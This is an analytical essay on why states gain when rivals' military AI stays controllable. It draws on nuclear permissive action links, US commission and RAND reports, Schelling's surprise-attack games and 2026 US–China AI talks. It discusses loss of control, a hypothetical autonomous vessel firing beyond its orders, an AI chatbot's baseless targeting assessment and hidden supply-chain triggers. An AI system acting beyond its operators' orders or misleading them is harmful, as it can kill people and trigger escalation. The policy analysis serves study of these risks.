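# Why a state benefits when its adversary's military AI is controllable

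## The claim and the terms it needs

A rival's weapon can harm a state in ways the rival's commanders never intended. It may malfunction, someone may fire it without authority, or, if software picks its targets, it may attack something the commanders did not want to hit. Some people therefore argue that a state should want its adversary's weapons to be *controllable*, meaning that they do what their legitimate commanders order, act only on those orders, and stop when told to. American officials acted on this argument in the early 1960s with respect to Soviet nuclear weapons. Since about 2020, a few people in and around the US government have applied it to military AI.

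In a hypothetical case, a navy sends an armed, uncrewed patrol vessel into a disputed strait with orders to observe and to fire only on craft that attack it. When a foreign supply ship turns across its bow, the vessel's software classifies the turn as an attack and opens fire, killing sailors. No officer chose to fire, and the officer on watch ashore would have stopped it if the pictures had arrived a minute sooner. The government that owns the supply ship knows only that a rival's warship has killed its citizens, and it has to decide quickly how to respond. It also had no say in how the rival tested the software.

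The claim that this government should nonetheless care about the rival's testing, and might even help with it, rests on three premises:

1. A rival's weapons can do a state serious harm without anyone on the rival's side having decided to do it.
2. Better control over those weapons makes such harm less likely.
3. The state gains more from the lower risk than it loses from whatever better control adds to the rival's strength.

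The comparison of gain and loss can go into symbols. Let $p_0$ be the chance, over some period, that the rival's weapons do serious unintended harm under their present controls, $p_1$ the chance under better ones, and $H$ the size of the harm, including any war that follows from it. Let $q$ be the chance of a war that the rival starts on purpose, and $G$ the extra damage that its better-controlled weapons would do in that war. The state comes out ahead when

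$$(p_0 - p_1)\,H > q\,G.$$

Nobody has good numbers for any of these terms, so the inequality is useful mainly for identifying where people disagree. Someone may doubt that $p_1$ is lower than $p_0$, because a navy that trusts its patrol vessels may send out more of them. Someone else may think $G$ is large, because a weapon that reliably hits the targets its commanders choose is a better weapon.

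Even if all three premises hold, they directly support only the conclusion that the state should hope its rival's weapons are controllable. Helping to make them controllable is a further step, because the rival has to accept the help and use it, and the helper may give away secrets in the process. That possible loss belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, and the state doesn't risk it by merely hoping.

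### Weapons, control and the ways it fails

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon can be autonomous in this sense and still be under human control. The US National Security Commission on AI (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, held that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the remaining steps can run by themselves and that person is still responsible for the result. No human triggers each shot from an autonomous weapon, even when it works perfectly, so "no one ordered it", said of the vessel in the strait, has to mean that the attack fell outside the orders its commanders gave.

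Governments define autonomous weapons differently. China tends to use a very narrow definition, Breaking Defense reported, counting only systems that "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated". Under that definition, the patrol vessel is not an autonomous weapon if somebody ashore could in principle have switched it off. The definition also lets China support a ban on autonomous weapons that would cover almost nothing a military might want to build.

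*Command and control* is the people, procedures and communications through which leaders direct their forces. For the vessel, these are the officers who wrote its orders, the rules about who may change them, and the link to shore. *Assurance* is the testing, evaluation and other evidence that justify confidence in how a system will behave. A weapon can be controllable without anyone having shown that it is, but its owner is then relying on it without evidence. In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before the forces receive it. It also requires new tests after changes to how the weapon operates. The Commission noted in 2021 that Russia and China had published nothing equivalent, and wrote that their procedures "are secret, if they exist at all". Secrecy is weak evidence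 of bad testing, but it gives a neighbour no grounds for confidence.

Control can fail at any part of the definition. The weapon may do something its commanders did not order, as when the vessel's software misreads a turn. Someone other than a legitimate commander, such as a hacker or a mutinous crew, may direct it. Or it may fail to stop, because an enemy has jammed the link or because the operators notice too late. These failures need different remedies, so specialists treat safety, security and use control separately. For example, a coded lock that keeps out a thief does not fix a bad sensor. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against or beyond its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it in time.

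Even when both work as designed, two autonomous systems from opposing forces may react to each other in a way that neither side tested. The Commission listed this among the routes to *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows more violent although no leader chose that. It also expected AI to speed up fighting generally, leaving less time to de-escalate. Better control of one side's weapons would help less here than with a faulty sensor, because the problem comes from how the two systems interact, and neither owner can test that alone.

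### What counts as sharing

"Sharing" safety technology can mean several things. At the least, one government describes an idea to another, such as telling it that it puts coded locks on its warheads, and why. The two might also exchange procedures, such as test standards or forms for reporting accidents. A government can go further and share research results, then working designs, and finally hardware, perhaps with engineers to install it. Each step helps the recipient more and reveals more. With software, the last steps merge because a copy of the code is the device.

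Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use *cooperation* to cover both *coordination* and *collaboration*. In coordination, parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue a common goal in parallel, as when ministers issue a statement of shared intentions. In collaboration, they pursue the goal jointly, as when two governments' institutes test a model together. They also describe one-sided sharing, in which the country that leads in a technology gives some of it away because doing so serves its own interests. Their example is the American disclosure of weapon locks to the Soviet Union, which worked partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without exposing anything sensitive about the weapons.

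Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose information that bears on national security. A partner could also plant a hidden weakness in jointly built infrastructure. The researchers consider two areas comparatively suitable for cooperation: methods of verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols.

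### Who has made the claim about AI

In 2020, Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology at the time, and later ran the research organisation RAND. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Matheny's phrase describes a goal but doesn't specify what the device would be.

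Matheny was also a member of the National Security Commission, a panel that Congress had set up to advise on AI, and its final report took up the idea the following year. The Commission started from the observation that the United States "cannot assume" that other countries will test their AI weapons well enough for them to act as intended. It made five recommendations:

- The United States should state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
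- It should discuss AI's effect on *crisis stability* (the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that it must) in its existing dialogue with Russia, and set up an equivalent with China.
- It should work out standards with allies for developing, testing and using such weapons.
- It should look for technical means of verifying future arms control agreements on AI weapons.
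- It should fund research on features that keep the weapons from spreading or from working for the wrong people.

In the proposed talks with Russia and China, American officials would raise their concerns, press for rigorous testing and explain how an unsafe system could set off a conflict. In time, the three countries might agree on rules of the road for autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, and build in "automated escalation tripwires" that would, in certain situations, prevent a conflict from escalating without human intervention.

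The Commission raises sharing in connection with research on misuse. The features it had in mind would stop unauthorised people from using a weapon or reprogramming it by changing key settings. "If appropriate", it wrote, the United States could share such methods with Russia and China, and possibly with other countries, to prevent proliferation or loss of control. The Commission firmly recommends funding the research but presents sharing only as a later option. NSCAI's online summary of the chapter omits the sentence about Russia and China.

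An endnote expresses more doubt. It cites the PAL as a precedent (dating the disclosure to the 1970s, about a decade too late) but says it is unclear whether AI has any equivalent, meaning a technology that would reduce unauthorised or accidental escalation without also greatly improving the weapon's military performance. The strait shows why such a technology is hard to find. A lock against unauthorised users would have saved nobody there, because no unauthorised user was involved. A better classifier would have saved lives, but it would also make the vessel more dangerous to the ships it is supposed to attack. The Commission proposed to consider any future cases one at a time.

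The same chapter opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argues that states cannot agree on a definition, that nobody could verify compliance, and that Russian and Chinese promises would probably be empty. A state can distrust a rival's promises and still consider giving it lock technology, because the rival has its own reasons to install a lock, whereas a ban would require it to give up something it wants. Few governments want their officers or their enemies to be able to fire their weapons without permission.

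Karson Elmgren returned to the argument in January 2025, in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*. He endorses the aim with little reservation, writing that, as with PALs, the United States may wish "to keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety". He has doubts about the means, because much safety technology has other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, can instil whatever values the raters hold, including Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve as training material for them. Research into the inner workings of models, meant to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips.

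Elmgren therefore leans towards cooperation on nontechnical matters: frameworks for managing risk, agreed "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it. He grants some truth to the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will find most of the technical insights anyway, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter. He also worries that safer systems might tempt their owners to use them more boldly. He does want early contact between experts. In his RAND commentary, he takes the history of PALs to suggest that prior engagement made sharing with the Soviet Union possible, and that the lack of it hindered sharing with China and Pakistan.

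His examples come mostly from general-purpose AI models. They apply less directly to, for example, a procedure for testing whether a patrol vessel breaks off an attack on command. A navy could describe that procedure without revealing how the vessel finds its targets.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Bucknall and colleagues record that AI became a topic at meetings between the leaders of the United States and China in 2023, and that the two governments held a dedicated dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on September 23–25, 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and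 understandings* (2026) lists the same two items, with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together, and they differ in little else. Both refer to "risks and benefits" and neither mentions weapons. Xinhua separately reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the AI channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

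One candidate had just become public in a CNN report of September 18, which Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells. According to CNN, an analyst with US special operations forces used an AI chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced an assessment that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party had assembled when a senior analyst reread the assessment and found it baseless. CNN had four sources; the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. The Huxiu article infers from the dates that the episode led to the incident channel, but neither government has drawn that link. If the account is accurate, the episode resembles the case in the strait, with the important difference that the error entered through command and control and no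 weapon malfunctioned. China would have had reason to wish the American system were more reliable.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese account contains nothing about military decisions. Trump instead emphasized the danger that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

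The military part came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He narrows this to "major military actions" in the same sentence, and later to the launch of a "major military operation". Neither government included the agreement in its written statements after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither had explained how it would work. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower but firmer statement, affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the Commission had recommended. The White House included this in a statement,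 and China's official summary echoed it, as Reuters reported in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

Bessent's narrower wording would not cover the vessel in the strait. Officers launched it, so a human was involved in the decision, and shooting one supply ship is hardly a major operation. The wording concerns who decides to use force. It does not address whether the weapon then does what they decided, and the two governments had published nothing about that.

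## Safety, security and use control as three separate reasons

A foreign state's stake in preventing accidental nuclear explosions differs from its stake in preventing unauthorised ones, though writers on nuclear cooperation often mention the two together. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) does so when introducing the Cold War record.

*Safety* means protection against accidental harm. *Security* means protection against theft, seizure, hacking or tampering by outsiders or disloyal insiders. *Use control* means the technical and procedural barriers that stop anyone from using a weapon without an order from the proper authority.

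Safety, security and use control are easiest to tell apart by who or what sets off the weapon. In a safety failure, an accident such as a fire or a faulty sensor sets it off. In a security failure, the person responsible either had no right to access the weapon or betrayed the people who trusted him with it. Use control mainly concerns an officer who holds the weapon lawfully and operates it correctly, but has no order to fire from anyone with the authority to give one.

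Official definitions are less tidy. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear weapons, "safety" covers unauthorised actions as well as accidents, and some devices serve two purposes at once. The distinction is still useful for working out what a foreign state gains. The gain from better control, $(p_0 - p_1)H$, breaks into three parts:

$$\Delta p_{\text{acc}}\,H_{\text{acc}} + \Delta p_{\text{sec}}\,H_{\text{sec}} + \Delta p_{\text{use}}\,H_{\text{use}}$$

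Each $\Delta p$ is how much a measure lowers the chance of an accident, a security breach or an unauthorised use. Each $H$ is the harm such an event would do to the foreign state. The $H$ terms differ because the three kinds of failure tend to hurt different people.

### Safety

American crews at first kept nuclear bombs safe by carrying them in two pieces. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes how a crew carried the capsule of nuclear material separately and put it into the weapon at the last moment, sometimes when the aircraft was already on its way to the target. This made a nuclear explosion impossible when a bomber carrying a nuclear weapon crashed near Albuquerque in 1950. The United States abandoned the practice because it feared a surprise attack that would leave too little time for assembly. Engineers then had to make a complete weapon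 that would not go off in a crash.

Engineers began by guessing how a damaged weapon would behave. They assumed, for instance, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, call some of these assumptions "grossly misleading". A short circuit might disable the weapon, or it might cause further damage with unpredictable results.

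From the early 1970s, Sandia's engineers instead built weapons to fail in a known way. The parts needed for a nuclear explosion sit inside a barrier that keeps out electricity. Current can enter only through two switches in series, called stronglinks. Each switch responds only to its own pattern of pulses, often 24 long, which lightning or a crossed wire would almost never produce. Most lock up after a single error. A person has to supply one of the patterns, which the weapon doesn't store. The other comes from an *environmental sensing device*, which lets the warhead arm only after detecting the conditions of a real flight.

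On a ballistic missile, this device has to register the strong acceleration of launch, then a period of free fall, then the deceleration as the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. If the readings match, the device sends its pattern and the switch closes. A warhead sitting in a burning truck never produces these readings, so its switch stays open.

Flight conditions alone are not a sufficient safeguard, because an accident can produce them too. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. One came down under its parachute, much as it would have over a target. Also requiring a signal from a person protects against such accidents, because a disintegrating aircraft is very unlikely to produce that signal by chance.

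The weapon also has a *weaklink*, a part that it needs in order to fire and that fails early under stress. A common one is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, so a fire ruins it before breaching the barrier. Engineers credit a single stronglink with stopping all but about one accident in a thousand. Two that fail independently should let through one in a million, which is the Department of Defense's limit for a severe accident. For ordinary storage and handling, the limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.

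The charge that surrounds a warhead's nuclear core can be made of insensitive high explosive, which almost never detonates in a crash or a fire, while ordinary explosive may. Insensitive explosive is heavier and bulkier, so designers have left it out of some warheads.

For an autonomous weapon, the corresponding work is testing it in unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, glare, decoys or an odd-looking hull. Like the early nuclear calculations, these tests can cover only what people have thought of. It is hard to make an image classifier fail in one known way, since it will usually put some label on a scene unlike anything in its training. A separate, much simpler device might do better, for example by blocking the patrol vessel's gun until acoustic sensors had detected incoming fire, which is close to what an environmental sensing device does.

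A rival has a more direct interest in the safety of an armed patrol vessel than the Soviet Union had in the switches on American bombs. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Two of them, at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, spread nuclear material widely. This was *spillover harm*, damage from one state's weapon that falls on other states, but it fell on countries friendly to the United States. The Soviet Union had little direct stake in those crashes unless someone mistook one for an attack. An armed patrol vessel, by contrast, works among foreign ships every day.

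### Security

Guarding a nuclear weapon depends mostly on giving guards enough time to respond. Sensors should detect an intruder as far from the weapon as possible, and fences, walls and vaults should then delay him until the guards arrive. If he reaches the weapon anyway, the guards have orders to recover it immediately by any means necessary. The Pentagon stages mock attacks to test these defenses. Some weapons also contain a system that senses tampering and automatically destroys critical components.

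Walls don't protect nuclear weapons from people who are allowed inside, so the United States also screens the people who work with its weapons. Before someone may start, officials investigate their background, assess their health, review their personnel file, check their qualifications and interview them. Officials then re-evaluate them periodically.

Securing an AI weapon means guarding more than the machine. An intruder might copy the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine how it behaves. The owner may never notice, because copying leaves the original in place. An intruder might also alter the training data or break into the link that carries orders. The old precautions carry over to some extent. Programmers can go through the same checks as bomb technicians, and a navy can require a second engineer to approve every change before it reaches the fleet.

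The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed safety and security problems together as possible causes of failure. As the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, the list included human error, malfunctions and software errors, as well as "enemy cyber attacks" and infiltration of the supply chain. The version now in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. A single list makes sense if the aim is to prevent all unintended attacks, but ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a flaw that a supplier has hidden and that only a secret signal will trigger.

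A rival has a real but mixed interest in the security of the other side's military AI. Thieves and hackers choose their own targets, so the harm could fall on the owner, the rival or a third country. But the rival may also want to break in itself. If its intelligence services plan to disable the other side's drones in a war, better security would keep those services out too.

### Use control

Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found allied aircraft ready on the runway with American nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. By one account, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the man tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

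Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, set out what a lock on such weapons could be for in a memorandum of May 1962, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four aims, in order of technical difficulty:

1. Stopping a single deranged individual.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
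4. Making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner expected the available locks to work well against deranged individuals and to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. He thought protecting against seizure required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one. Kennedy chose the broadest of the five programmes on offer, which covered American as well as allied weapons in NATO commands at an estimated cost of about $23 million.

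The *permissive action link* (PAL) of that time was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code. The switch sat deep inside the weapon and interrupted its arming circuit, and a cable ran from it to a connector that the crew could reach. To unlock the weapon, the crew got the code from whoever held it, plugged a portable device into the connector and entered the code. This closed the switch and allowed the normal arming sequence to begin. Bombs that could not easily take the switch had a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug instead.

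Permissive action links (PALs) began as a check on the people holding the weapon, but they now also protect it against theft. Early PALs used four-digit codes. Someone who could try one code every five seconds would get through all 10,000 in 14 hours, and a skilled thief might wire around the lock. Later PALs take six or twelve digits and limit the number of tries. If a lock allowed ten attempts at a six-digit code, a thief's chance of guessing it would be one in 100,000. Too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, will disable the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. Some PALs also accept several codes, so that a headquarters can unlock one group of weapons and leave the others locked.

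The two-person rule works alongside the locks. Whenever anyone has access to an American nuclear weapon, at least two cleared people must be present, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes PALs that apply the same principle to arming by requiring two different codes to be entered at nearly the same moment.

None of this restrains a commander who already has the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer had it, the weapon would be as ready as before and control over it would be no stronger.

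An autonomous weapon keeps selecting targets after release, so it needs controls beyond an initial lock. The closest equivalent to a PAL is a requirement that the weapon act only on messages with a valid cryptographic signature from an authorised headquarters. Its software can also prevent it from firing outside a set area or after a set time, and its operators need a way to recall it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* also proposes points in a mission where a person must review the weapon's status before it can continue. These reviews would be more frequent in a city than underwater or in space, where conditions change less.

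Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy confine them to semi-autonomous use, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If only a rule stops an officer from switching on full autonomy, his superiors are relying on him to obey it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what they do and take corrective action. That definition covers stopping a weapon but does not address who may order it to fire.

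Of the three, use control probably matters most to a foreign state. An accident may hurt only the state that owns the weapon, and a thief may want to attack someone else. But an officer who fires without orders will usually fire a working weapon at the adversary he faces, when both sides are already alarmed.

### Four cases

Suppose a drone with genuine software and proper orders mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat and sinks it. This is a failure of safety, and neither guards nor codes would have prevented it. The National Security Commission called misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent engagements in combat and expected more accurate target recognition to reduce it.

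People make the same mistake. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, his men hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He opposes leaving such decisions to machines in close ground combat but thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings, such as the open ocean. Coastal fishing grounds are much more cluttered. A limit on the drone's operating area that kept it out of them would also have saved the boat, so a measure meant for use control can sometimes prevent an accident.

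A hacker could take over a swarm of drones that had passed every test and send it against a foreign base. The drones would hit exactly what the hacker chose. Authenticated orders would stop someone who only imitated the headquarters' radio traffic, but not someone who had stolen the key that signs the orders or altered the software that checks them. That person could probably block a recall too. The government under attack would see the owner's drones and blame the owner. A third party that wanted the two countries to fight might hack the swarm for that reason.

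A local commander who releases his weapons early may have passed the personnel checks and belong at his post, and his weapons may be working properly. In that case, only a barrier he cannot open himself will stop him. That barrier is useless if headquarters has already sent him the codes for fear of losing contact. If his government has delegated the decision to him, as governments with less centralised command may do, his attack is authorised, however rash, and use control has not failed.

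The hardest case for the argument is a head of state who lawfully orders an attack. The weapons hit their targets, nobody interferes with them, and the codes arrive and work. Safety, security and use control have all succeeded, and the country under attack is worse off as a result. In the United States, the president has sole authority to use nuclear weapons, and the Department of Defense's use control policy is meant to preserve that authority while making authorised use quick. Use control does not stop an authorised order from being carried out, even if the order is a bad one. In the earlier inequality, none of the three lowers $q$, the chance that the rival starts a war on purpose.

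Use control could raise the risk of a deliberate attack. A leader who doubts his officers' loyalty has a reason to keep his weapons in storage, and good locks weaken that reason. He may also need fewer people to cooperate. The two-person rule leaves people in the chain of command who might refuse a lawful order, although it isn't meant to give them a veto. If a swarm acts on any correctly signed message, there may be nobody left who could refuse.

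### Always and never

People who work on nuclear weapons speak of the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders it to and must never go off otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* combines both demands in one definition, which requires barriers to permit "timely authorized use" and to prevent or delay unauthorised use.

The demands conflict because each added barrier must also open when a proper order is given. Let $a$ be the chance that an accident opens a given barrier, and $b$ the chance that a proper order fails to open it. With $n$ independent barriers in a row, an accident gets through them all with probability $a^n$. A proper order fails with probability $1-(1-b)^n$, which is roughly $nb$ when $b$ is small. If $a$ and $b$ are both one in a thousand, adding a second barrier cuts the accident risk to one in a million but raises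 the chance of a dud to about one in five hundred. Extra barriers can therefore make accidents much less likely with only a small loss of reliability.

Codes are more troublesome. Wiesner reported general agreement that the new switches would not make the weapons less reliable, but a weapon can't be used if its code doesn't arrive. A government that keeps the codes at a distant headquarters is protected against a rash officer, but an enemy who destroys the headquarters may leave its weapons unusable. Giving the codes to the units reduces that risk but weakens the protection against a rash officer. The US Navy long kept PALs off its submarine missiles, partly because messages to submerged boats were slow and uncertain, and relied instead on launch procedures that involved most of the crew.

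For an autonomous weapon, the conflict is sharpest when the link to its operators fails. CSIS notes that most of today's uncrewed systems need that link continuously and tend to crash or drift off course without it. Militaries want more autonomy largely to fix this weakness. A patrol vessel that holds its fire whenever it loses contact is safer for everyone else's shipping, but an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. If it is built to keep fighting instead, its owners can't call it back while the link is down. Its neighbours would prefer that it hold fire, but a navy that expects jamming has good reason to let it fight on.

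## Why arms control theory says rivals share an interest in each other's command and control

Between 1958 and 1961, a small group of American scholars, thinking of Soviet bombers and missiles, developed the idea that a state may want its enemy's forces to be well run. They called their subject *arms control* to distinguish it from disarmament. In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the mathematician Donald Brennan defined it as a cooperative approach to armament policy, though the cooperation could be tacit or grudging. Arms control might reduce weapons, restrict where states put them, or even add certain kinds. Jerome Wiesner, who wrote the 1962 memorandum on weapon locks for Kennedy, chaired the issue's guest editorial board.

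Arms control theorists' immediate worry was surprise attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued that the nuclear balance was "in fact precarious" and that deterrence would take continuing effort. Many people had assumed that neither superpower would dare to strike once both had nuclear weapons. But an attacker who destroyed the other side's bombers on the ground might escape most of the retaliation.

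### Both sides can lose

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied most of the theory. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first printed in the 1960 issue, he denied that every Soviet gain was an American loss. "We can both suffer losses", he wrote, and this left room for cooperation. Brennan made a similar point. He argued that both superpowers had become much less safe since 1946, even as people debated which had pulled ahead, and that neither could be sure an accident or a misunderstanding would not set off the other's forces.

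The idea that rivals can have common interests was less obvious when Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) than it now looks. In a preface he added in 1980, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was enthusiastic about the book. Strachey had always thought of conflict and common interest as separable, and had learned from the book that they could be parts of one structure.

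Rivals can share this interest without trusting each other. Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other might even get in the way, because the two governments had to be clear about why they were cooperating. He pointed to ancient despots who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass while hating each other.

### Accidents, decisions and time

Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." When the patrol vessel in the strait accidentally kills foreign sailors, the deaths can trigger a war, but only if governments decide to fight. Reducing the risk of war therefore requires both preventing accidents and creating conditions in which leaders can make good decisions after one happens.

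In Schelling's account, leaders decide badly mostly because they are rushed. A leader who thinks an attack may be under way has to compare the war he could start now with the worse war he might suffer if he waits. If his missiles can survive an attack, he has time to find out what happened. Otherwise, he has to use them on doubtful evidence or risk losing them. Schelling thought forces that don't need warning to survive an attack benefit both sides. Their owner can wait, and the enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a hasty decision and can wait too.

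This is why he separated the *balance* between two forces from its *stability*. Two gunfighters in the Old West were evenly matched, but the balance was unstable because whoever fired first lived. The balance between nuclear powers is stable only if neither can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving it.

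Schelling applied this argument to the US Navy's urgent search for better ways to find Soviet submarines. He agreed that the Navy had to look, since the Soviet Union might find the method first, but suggested that Americans should also hope the problem had no solution. He reasoned that if Soviet leaders had to worry about losing their missiles to a surprise attack, Americans had to worry about it too.

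Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out these ideas in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wrote that the "most mischievous character" of the strategic weapons of the time was the advantage they might give to whoever started a war. Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) treats this concern with crisis stability as the central contribution of the writers of 1960. Crisis stability depends on how much a state gains by attacking first and how likely it thinks war is, and a rival's command and control affects both.

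### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling introduced the problem with the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence.

Schelling set up a game to see whether such fears could drive rational people to shoot. Each of two states either waits or attacks. Each gets 1 if both wait and 0 if both attack at once. If one attacks by surprise while the other waits, the attacker gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. In each cell below, the state's payoff comes first and its rival's second.

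| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **State attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Neither side has reason to attack a rival that is certain to wait, because peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack. Now suppose there is a chance $P$ that the rival's forces attack although its leaders should have chosen to wait. Schelling left the cause open. The leaders may be irrational, they may secretly prefer war, or somebody may launch the force by mistake. If $h$ is the value of a successful surprise attack (0.5 in the table), then waiting is worth $(1-P) - hP$ and attacking is worth $(1-P)h$.

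| Chance that the rival attacks anyway | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The state does better to wait as long as $P < 1-h$, which is one half here. Above that, it does better to strike first, although it would much rather have peace. The rival can work this out too, so it also attacks, and both end up with 0.

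In this game, a 20 per cent chance of attack doesn't grow step by step as each side allows for the other's fear, then for the other's fear of its own fear, and so on. If both sides know the two basic chances and both chances are under the limit, neither side has a reason to strike first, and each knows that the other has none. The suspicions stop there, and the chances of attack don't change. If either chance is over the limit, both sides attack.

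This all-or-nothing result means that once the rival's $P$ is over the limit, war follows whatever a government's own $P$ is. The government could put perfect locks on every warhead it owns and still end up at war, because the danger comes from the rival's forces and from what both sides know about them.

A small risk can also exceed the limit if the crisis lasts long enough. In another version, the two sides take turns, and each turn carries some risk of an unintended attack. A risk of 5 per cent per turn is far below the limit of 50 per cent. Over 14 turns, however, the cumulative risk reaches 51 per cent, and a player who expects the crisis to last that long should attack at once.

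### How fear can feed on itself

Schelling did find conditions under which a slight chance of attack gradually grows. One is that people act out of nervousness as well as calculation. As the householder becomes more frightened, he becomes more likely to fire. The burglar sees this and becomes more frightened too, which in turn frightens the householder further.

In a simple version, the outcome depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Each side starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking and adds half of whatever chance it sees on the other side. Both chances rise from 2 per cent to 3, then to 3.5, and eventually settle at 4. In general, with a starting chance $a$ and a reaction $k$ below 1, both settle at $a/(1-k)$. If each side adds nine tenths of what it sees, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until someone attacks.

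Perfectly calm leaders can produce the same effect if they rely on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake bombers for seagulls or seagulls for bombers. For a given budget, guarding against one error usually means accepting more of the other. When an attack seems more likely, a sensible leader demands less evidence before responding, which makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. His rival observes this and lowers its own standard of evidence. Each has made a reasonable choice given what the other did, and both are in more danger than before. (Schelling noted an exception. A rival that is harder to surprise is also less worth attacking, and this can outweigh the greater risk of false alarms.)

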